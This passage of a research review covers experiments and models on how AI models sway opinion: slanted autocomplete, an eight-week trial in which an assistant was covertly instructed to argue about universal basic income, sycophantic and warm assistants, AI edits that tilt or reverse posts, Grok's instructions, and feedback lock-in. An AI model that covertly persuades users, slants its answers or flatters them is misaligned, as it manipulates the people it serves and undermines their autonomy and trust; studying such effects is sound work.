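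Some of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used an autocomplete tool slanted in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of AI-written arguments for testing before writing, which had a weaker effect. So seeing suggestions while writing seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

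The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of tool users who accepted none of the suggested words. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group has no matching randomized comparison group. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with a tool accepted fewer of its suggestions, which would tend to make an effect in this group harder to find.

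In the other experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who used the slanted tool moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Some participants read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither measure reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the tool's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

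Warnings have worked somewhat better against open persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of what most economists consider a misconception, for example about rent control or trade deficits. Some participants had first read that it was biased against their own party, which reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. Participants who got this warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Autocomplete users have nobody to argue with, which may be why warnings did less there. The warnings also differed, since a bias against one's own party is more provoking than a bias on fracking.

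The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a benefit of this size. If its 1,097 participants were divided equally among four groups (unaided, no warning, warning before, warning after), each group had about 274 people. The minimum detectable difference between two groups was then

2.8 × √(2/274) ≈ 0.24 SD

although the earlier answers would bring this down somewhat. A warning that cut a shift of, say, 0.4 SD by 28% would reduce it by only 0.11 SD. The experiment is good evidence that warnings don't remove the effect, but not that they are useless.

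### Deliberation as a standard for acceptable shifts

None of these experiments can show whether the changes in opinion were for the better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing them with the changes that organised deliberation produces. In a *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and are then surveyed again. People who disagree about rent control may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind, so the benchmark doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which opinions are correct.

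Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people in them said their views had changed.

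Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence was broadly desirable, though modest compared with that of models instructed to persuade.

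An assistant's opinion shifts can correlate with those from deliberation even if the assistant is slanted. For example, if deliberation moves opinion on three proposals 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points to the left, and an assistant moves it 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points to the left, the correlation is perfect, yet the assistant has pushed people half a point further left than deliberation on every proposal. Anyone who uses the benchmark to look for slant should also compare the sizes of the shifts on each proposal.

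The spread of opinion can differ even when the averages match. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation of answers fell by 0.13 points on a scale of 0 to 10. After the conversations with models, it rose by 0.11 points for the political proposals and 0.10 for the proposals about chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not clearly change after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. The difference could also arise because participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, while a user talks to an assistant alone.

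Answers were significantly more spread out after the conversations than before, but the increase was not significantly different from the travel group's (p = 0.07). The travel group is the proper comparison, because answers can spread out simply when people consider the same questions again. It is therefore too early to conclude that chatbots polarise people. The experiment does show that the conversations did not reproduce the narrowing of party differences found in the polls. If that narrowing is part of what makes deliberation a good standard, the models met the standard only in part.

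The six models had similar effects, but the comparison could have missed a slant peculiar to one company's assistant. With 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. Without adjusting for participants' earlier answers, a comparison of two models on one topic could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 SD, and one assistant's slant could easily be smaller than that.

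The benchmark also requires a recent deliberative poll on the same question. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last such poll. They accept that an assistant might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll did, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate and not proof of harm. They would be especially concerned if the mismatch benefited the company behind the model. About half of their proposals concern how chatbots should behave, in which those companies have an obvious interest.

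### From one exposure to a population

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would read or discuss and measured the outcome soon afterwards. This design makes the effect per exposure fairly easy to estimate, but it doesn't show how often such exposures happen in ordinary life. For example, an experiment on the Seattle General Strike can include people who would never ask a chatbot about it.

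The experiments also cannot show whether effects last or build up. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound if somebody uses chatbots often. They cannot simply add up, however. If two default summaries move a reader by 0.14 SD, two a week for a year would move the reader by more than 7 SD, further than almost anyone is from the average. So the effects must fade, or later summaries must add less than earlier ones. An experiment with one exposure and one survey cannot show which happens. An experiment on one assistant also cannot show whether its effect cancels out in the population average, as it would if a rival assistant moved as many people equally far the other way.

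Most of the slants in these experiments were also far stronger than the one in the rent control example. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one deliberately, to see what was possible. Of the full sentences that their tool suggested, 86% supported the intended side and at most 6% opposed it, a margin of at least 80 percentage points. An assistant that opens with the case for rent control in 52% of its answers, and with the case against in 48%, has a margin of 4 points. If influence were proportional to the margin, an effect of 0.2 SD would shrink to

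0.2 × 4/80 = 0.01 SD

or half a percentage point on an evenly divided question. Nobody has shown that influence is proportional in this way, and a weak slant might have no effect at all. To find out, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups. The two groups together would be four times the size of the Levers study, but only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

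## Experiments that follow people for weeks

Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant to find out how often people meet slanted content when they choose their own subjects, and how long the effects of that content last. They had 3,160 people use the assistant in the summer of 2026, and gave some of them a version with hidden instructions to persuade.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who signed up got an assistant much like commercial assistants, with web search, voice and file upload, and could import their preferences from an assistant they already used. They spent the first four weeks getting used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The new assistant behaved normally during this time, apart from a side experiment on social media.

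The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 participants to an assistant instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 participants kept the unmodified assistant. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic.

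Americans should have been relatively easy to persuade about universal basic income. Few of them have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work.

In the final survey, some of the people who had used the unmodified assistant also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. This conventional short experiment within the longer one let the researchers compare the two kinds of persuasion with the same questions, in the same population and at the same time.

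Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the assistant argued, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.018. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

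The smaller effect is only just statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for movement in the expected direction only, and it gave p = 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The minimum detectable effect in a two-sided test was

2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 SD

If the true effect was 0.034 SD, even the one-sided test had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. The result is about as consistent with an effect twice that size as with no effect.

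The earlier surveys made the trial much more precise. For the 2,566 people who answered the final survey, a comparison of raw averages would have had a standard error of almost 0.04 SD. The researchers roughly halved this by adjusting mainly for what each person had said about UBI before the eight weeks began. Without the adjustment, the same precision would have required about four times as many participants.

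### Few openings and weak arguments

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention of UBI.

Some mentions of UBI did not argue for the assigned side, and only 44% of the group had a conversation that contained such an argument. Each person had an average of about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and 1.2 of them argued for the assigned side. The passages naming UBI were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A typical participant therefore read at most a paragraph or two of persuasion during the whole treatment.

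Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effect on people who met one because of the instructions at 0.068 SD. Multiplying the two gives

0.51 × 0.068 SD ≈ 0.035 SD

which is the observed effect, apart from rounding. The figures have to agree, because the researchers got 0.068 by dividing the overall effect by the rise in exposure. This division assumes that the instructions affected opinion only through these conversations. If more neutral mentions of UBI also moved people in the assigned direction, 0.068 is too high.

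The same figures help explain why covert argument had a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. If the 51% of participants who met an argument had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD. Limited exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect of each exposure for a factor of about five. Even if every participant had met an argument, the covert version would probably have had a small effect.

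The covert arguments may have had a weaker effect partly because it faded. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but some had last read a covert argument weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those whose conversations had offered one in the seven days before it. This would fit an effect that faded within days, but the researchers had not planned the analysis, and participants chose when to talk about money.

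### Whether the effect grew

The researchers asked one of the UBI questions every week. Their seven estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None was distinguishable from zero, and they showed no sign of growth. This is only weak evidence that covert persuasion does not build up. At most a third of the group had been exposed after five weeks, so at 0.068 SD per exposed person the expected effect was about 0.02 SD, roughly the same size as the standard errors of the weekly estimates. A slow rise from zero to 0.034 SD would have been very hard to distinguish from no change.

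Velez and colleagues also tested whether people changed their views more when their conversations gave the assistant more openings to bring up UBI. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the hidden instructions switched on and counted how often the assistant would have brought up UBI. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But they found no larger effect among people with more predicted openings.

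This result rules out less than it seems to. An overall effect of 0.034 SD from 1.2 persuasive conversations works out at about 0.028 SD each. The extra 1.1 conversations would then have moved the top third by only 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. The standard error of a comparison between two thirds of the sample is roughly

0.018 × √3 × √2 ≈ 0.044 SD

so the trial could not have detected such a difference. It is evidence against a steep rise with each extra conversation, but a gradual one remains possible.

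### What users noticed

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). The researchers added these questions late in the trial and treat the results as exploratory.

The ratings of bias moved more than three times as far as opinions on UBI. A company that compared average ratings of two versions of its assistant might notice this kind of persuasion before it showed up in an opinion survey, even though few users could say what was wrong. But everyone in the covert group heard arguments against their own view, and all participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. A slant in one direction would match many users' views, and people in the autocomplete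 experiments rarely noticed a slant they agreed with.

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost because it can drive users away. They base this on what participants said they would do. The covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments gave people a reason to stay.

### A favourable account of social media

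The side experiment is closer to a test of assistant tone. For nine days in July, before the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned the 4,423 enrolled people to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. When the subject came up, one version stressed the benefits for mental health and did not volunteer the harms, while the other gave roughly equal weight to both.

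While the two versions were still running, the favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD in favour of social media. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and in surveys over the following weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

Most of the change came from two statements about harm. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD, while support for banning children under 16 from social media fell by 0.045 SD, which could easily be chance. Similarly, readers of the false crime story on Focus Online changed their factual beliefs a lot but barely changed their views on what should be done.

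This experiment shows that selective emphasis by an assistant can have effects that last for weeks. However, the researchers did not publish an analysis plan beforehand, and only 52% to 66% of participants answered each survey. The favourable version was also instructed to persuade and to look for supportive sources, so its slant was far stronger than a two-point tilt in the order of arguments.

Exposure was also much higher than normal. If only one user in twenty had raised social media unprompted, the average effect across all users would have been about 0.05 × 0.168 ≈ 0.008 SD. But people who discussed social media every month might be affected again before the earlier effect faded, though the researchers did not test this.

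### How far the main result applies

Velez and colleagues conclude that short experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion. They think it may be hard to make a chatbot persuade people undetected just by changing its instructions. The evidence supports this well for occasional remarks inserted into other conversations. But when an assistant slants its ordinary answers, the user has already raised the subject, so there is no odd digression to notice.

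Such a slant can only affect people who ask about the topic. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. A slant on abortion alone would have reached very few people in eight weeks. A general left-wing or right-wing slant would affect many more conversations, but the researchers point out that outside auditors would also have more answers in which to detect it.

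The researchers changed only the system prompt. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which the Levers study found to be effective. But the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have made up their minds. Their participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand, and were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first to see whether the effect lasted, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

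The assistant also pushed people in opposite directions. The 468 people who had opposed UBI moved towards it by 0.057 SD, and the 855 who had supported it moved away by 0.022 SD. If the members of each group who answered the final survey are typical, the average shift towards UBI was

(468 × 0.057 − 855 × 0.022) / 1,323 ≈ 0.006 SD

A poll tracking average support would have missed nearly all of this small effect. A slanted commercial assistant would push everyone the same way, and many users would hear arguments they already accepted, but the trial does not show how those users would respond.

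### Changing the feed on Facebook and Instagram

Technology companies can run much larger trials. Around the 2020 American election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran trials that changed what consenting users saw. Guess and colleagues (2023) report one of these trials in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, some users saw the newest posts first instead of posts that an algorithm had selected and ordered. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

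People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation or other main attitudes.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) describe a trial with 23,377 users. They cut the content people saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims.

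In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had some of them leave the platforms for six weeks before the vote. Leaving had close to zero effect on polarisation and on the perceived legitimacy of the election. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of general news. It may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, although that estimate missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

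These trials make large effects over weeks or months unlikely, but they were barely large enough to find one like that of the covert assistant. With 23,000 people in two equal groups, and without adjusting for earlier answers, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2/11,500) ≈ 0.037 SD

Another dispute concerns what the feed trial compared. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) argued that Meta had changed its algorithm during the trial through emergency measures around the election. They found that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell during this period. If they are right, the control group saw less untrustworthy news than usual, and the comparison may not apply to Facebook at other times. An outside researcher comparing two versions of an AI assistant would run the same risk if the company updated the standard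 version during the study.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous. But he argued in *Independence by permission* (2023) that it shouldn't be a model for future work because Meta had too much control over it, since the academics depended on the company for data and to know what they could ask.

Randomising individuals also misses effects that pass between people. Participants with a changed feed still had friends, journalists and politicians who used the ordinary one. Most had also used Facebook for years, so three months with a different feed may not undo the old one's effects. Both problems would affect holdout groups run by AI companies.

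### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Kalla had already run a long media experiment with David Broockman, published as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They explain in an interview with Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN. In September 2020, they paid some of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, but only if the viewers correctly answered quizzes on the programmes. On average, participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right.

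According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people were in the paid group and 459 in the control group. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, a much stronger treatment than 1.2 short arguments in eight weeks.

The two channels differed mostly in what they covered. CNN gave more time to COVID-19 and the integrity of the election, while Fox News gave more to race and protests. Broockman and Kalla call this *partisan coverage filtering*, in which a channel reports information that helps its side and leaves out information that hurts it. An assistant could do the same by giving accurate answers that regularly omit certain facts.

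The switch changed what viewers believed and what they considered important. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that people paid to watch CNN were 13 percentage points less likely to agree that many more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus. Ratings of Trump fell by about 3 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale for rating how warmly one feels towards someone. Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted, which party they identified with, or their attitudes to race, climate change and policing.

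The sample was small, however. With 304 and 459 people, the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(1/304 + 1/459) ≈ 0.21 SD

or about 10 percentage points on an evenly divided question, although earlier answers would reduce this. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate change in attitudes to climate change. It is strong evidence that a few weeks of different coverage can change beliefs even among committed partisans, about nine in ten of whom were Republicans. It is weaker evidence that deeper attitudes stay put.

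Yale Alumni Magazine reports that many of the effects had apparently faded by a later survey. Viewers went back to Fox News once the payments stopped, so the fading may reflect renewed exposure to Fox as well as forgetting, and the trial does not show how much each contributed. Users of an AI assistant with a constant slant would keep being exposed to that slant unless they switched products.

### Trials that changed an assistant's manner

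Warmth and agreement are also part of an assistant's tone, and they can be present in every conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama model to make it warmer or colder by several different amounts, then recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their emotional lives and others discussed British policy.

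After a month, people who had used a warm version of the assistant scored 4.93 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious than people who had used a cold version. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. None of the versions had instructions to argue that it is, so a change in manner can alter a general belief about the world.

The researchers compared warm versions with cold ones, so the cold versions may have lowered the belief as much as the warm versions raised it. Warm versions were also much more likely to agree with users in tests, so agreement may explain part of the effect.

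Kirk and colleagues infer that changing the belief takes repeated conversations, because they found no significant difference (0.88 points) in a separate trial in which 1,506 people had just one. But they asked those people about consciousness a month after the conversation, so a single conversation could have had an effect that then faded. In the longer trial, they asked people on the last day of their conversations. They also did not randomly assign people between the two trials. A better test would be to question one group right after a single conversation and another right after its twentieth.

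In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant every other day for three weeks, or use no assistant. Users of the affirming assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social lives 0.20 SD lower than users of the neutral one did. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. This shift in where they would seek advice appeared early and persisted, but did not grow steadily over the three weeks.

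An effect of 0.2 SD is about six times that of covert argument about UBI, likely in part because the affirming manner was present in every conversation and arguments about UBI in very few. But the outcomes are very different, and people may change how they feel about asking a chatbot for advice more readily than what they think of a government programme. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues report effects on political opinions in these trials.

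*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant for five days. Some versions of the assistant used personal information about the participant and one did not. The trial did not test political beliefs. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The trial had no group that went without an assistant, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

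The UBI trial had no such group either. Everyone in it used the same underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so it could not measure the effect of any slant these models already had on economic policy.

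## Models of how small biases could add up

The eight-week trial found that an assistant had an effect of 0.034 SD on the people who used it. The effect could grow if those people influenced others, or if a company trained its next model on what its users had written. Researchers have studied both possibilities mainly with mathematical models.

### Edits that change the message

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, started with tools that edit people's posts, such as one LinkedIn offered for more than two years. On 13 contested topics, they had nine language models either turn an argument into a post or improve an existing one. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers scored the text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

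All nine models tilted the posts, and models from different companies mostly tilted them the same way. The edits moved posts towards gun control, feminism and legal abortion, and away from atheism and the death penalty. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, since users would probably reject them, but such reversals were common. Google's small Gemma 3 12B model reversed 61% of posts against feminism and 0.4% of posts in favour. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna reversed 19% and 0.9%, respectively.

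Some of these changes may have little to do with politics. One model turned a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax into a sincere warning. Gemma also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests a general tendency towards positive wording.

The classifiers also misjudge about 18% of human posts on feminism, nearly the same as the share whose stance GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to reverse. Random errors would not produce such a lopsided pattern, but mistaking polite wording for support would. When the researchers prompted Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the classifiers can detect a change in slant, but not that they score a faithful edit as no change. Human raters would be a better check.

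The opinions that models stated when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the slant of their edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tilted posts against it, so an auditor who only asked for their views would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

### How a tilt spreads through a network

To see what such edits could do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, people combine the opinion they started with and the opinions they see others express:

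xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is their starting opinion. The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function f represents the AI, and converts the opinion an author holds into the one readers see.

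For the mathematical analysis, the researchers assumed a simple form of f:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m is the fraction of the author's distance from ν that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and the influence each person has on others also adds up to 1, the average opinion in the long run moves by

shift = b × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

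compared with the same network without AI. Here b is the average tilt from editing everyone's starting opinion once. The shift is larger than b whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so the network amplifies the tilt if people are open to influence and the edits keep most of what the author meant.

A constant tilt, the limiting case m = 1, is the easiest to work through. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100 and average 50, stubbornness is 0.3, and the AI makes every message look 1 point more favourable than its author intended. The average then develops as follows:

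- Round 1: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 51 = 50.70
- Round 2: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 51.70 = 51.19
- Round 3: 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 52.19 ≈ 51.53

With a stubbornness of 0.3, opinion levels off at 50 + 0.7/0.3 ≈ 52.33, so a 1-point tilt produces a shift of 2.33 points. With a stubbornness of 0.5 the shift would be 1 point, and with 0.7 it would be 0.43 points, less than the original tilt. If the AI edited only a tenth of the messages, chosen at random, the 2.33-point shift would shrink to 0.23 points.

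If the AI instead pulled every message a tenth of the way towards 60 (m = 0.9, ν = 60), the first tilt would again be 1 point, but the average would rise by only 1.9 points. The average could never pass 60, because the pull weakens as people approach the AI's neutral point.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant that pushes its users directly. If it moves one person by u in each round while everyone around them uses something else, that person ends up about u from where they would have been. If it pushes everyone by u in each round, they also influence each other, and the average moves by u/λ. With a stubbornness λ of 0.3, an effect of 0.034 SD in a trial of scattered individuals would become 0.11 SD if the whole population used the same assistant, which is still small but more than three times as large.

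### Simulated networks and real people

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran the model on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They estimated f from Gemma's actual edits and let it edit the posts of up to 60% of users. In the long run, average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's tilt, by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. The shift was greatest when users were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

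The drift was simulated rather than observed. The follower links were real, but the researchers chose the users' opinions, their stubbornness and the share who used AI. The factor of 8.9 is also the largest across many settings. In the constant-tilt example, a factor that large would require a stubbornness of about 0.1, meaning people give nine-tenths of the weight to what others say.

The basic model has better support than most alternatives. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo consider it the only model of its kind tested in a consistent series of experiments with people. The studies that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite include work on small groups and book clubs, but people who have agreed to discuss a subject may be much more open to influence than people scrolling past posts about abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues also did not measure whether readers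 respond to an edited post as if its author had meant every word.

The result depends on stubbornness staying fixed. In the main model, the average opinion shifted further in the AI's direction when people were less stubborn. In a variant where people became less stubborn the further their neighbours' views were from their own starting opinion, the average shifted less far. The main model also leaves out news, personal experience and any tendency for people to react against posts they dislike. It doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so it cannot predict how long a shift would take.

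The model makes two testable predictions. First, an assistant should have a larger effect per user in communities where nearly everyone uses it than in those where few people do. A trial could test this by randomly varying the share of users across many separate communities. If the effect per user stayed the same, amplification through conversation would be unlikely. Second, the shift should disappear once the tilt stops, because people in the model stay attached to their starting opinions. This fits the side experiment on social media, in which the effect of a favourable assistant had largely faded nine weeks after the researchers removed its instructions. A shift that persisted for years after a company corrected the slant would count against the model.

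### One line in Grok's instructions

The tilt in the model depends partly on a platform's choices. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a button on X that asks Grok for background on a post. They rebuilt the feature from the instructions that X publishes and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Every answer contained three statements, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified each of the 1,170 statements as for abortion, against it or neutral.

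When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most supported its position and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38.

They then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Under the third, Grok should give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28), and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

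The evidence about the guideline is stronger than the evidence about the gap. The pro-life posts may have contained more claims for which Grok could find supporting facts, which would explain some of the gap. But the researchers tested the same posts with and without the guideline, so differences between the posts cannot explain its effect. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic, and a model did all the classifying.

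The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) presents the finding as an example of how a small decision by a platform can influence public discourse. The audit shows that such a decision can change what a great many readers see, but it did not measure what they believed afterwards. The audit was possible only because X publishes the instructions.

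### When an assistant learns from its own users

Retraining could make a bias grow even if users never talked to each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them gets a new measurement with some random error. They combine their own measurements with what others report, and weight each report by its stated precision. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so more confident reports count more.

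A *trust matrix*, W, records how far each of them discounts the others' claims. With three users it looks like this, where each row shows how much that participant trusts the others:

| | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number λ₁ is how strongly the AI learns from each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. (These are unrelated to the stubbornness λ above.) A value of 1 means taking a report's claimed precision at face value, and 0 means ignoring it. The precision that everyone claims then develops as

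q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

where q lists the precision of each participant's combined belief and p lists the precision that each has earned from their own measurements.

The problem is that evidence gets counted twice. A user tells the AI what they believe, the AI includes this in its estimate, and the user then treats that estimate as independent confirmation. If all users claim a precision of q, the AI adds up λ₁q from each of them. It passes the total back, and each user counts λ₂ times that total as new evidence. One round trip therefore returns (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × q.

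If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1, the feedback fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only one measurement at a time. New measurements soon barely change the group's estimate, and the group becomes certain of a value based mostly on the early ones. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, and all of them settled on a wrong value. With a product of 0.9, the simulations approached the true value.

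With N = 101, there are 100 users and the product is 100λ₁λ₂, so lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. If both are 0.11, each round trip multiplies confidence by 1.21. After 100 round trips, the loop has multiplied the weight of an early report by about 190 million, while each user has collected only about 200 measurements. If both are 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the echoes fade.

If the AI adds up its users' confidence as if each had independent evidence, then with a billion users almost any amount of trust would be enough for lock-in. If it instead averaged their reports, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, however many users there were. Lock-in would then happen only if people trusted the AI's estimate more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and they did not measure λ₁ or λ₂ for any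 real assistant.

Unlike the network model, this one includes outside evidence, but its users never realise that the AI is repeating what they told it. The AI also learns only from its own measurements and its users, whereas real AI models also learn from sources such as tasks with checkable answers. If people who had used an assistant for years still changed their minds readily when they saw new evidence, that would count against lock-in. Which wrong value a group settles on depends on chance, so separate groups should become sure of different things. If many separate groups drifted the same way, a shared slant would be a better explanation.

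Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people who consulted an "authority", which was another copy that could see the group's opinions. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged on an extreme view. However, the instructions described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, whereas real users can decide that a question is complicated.

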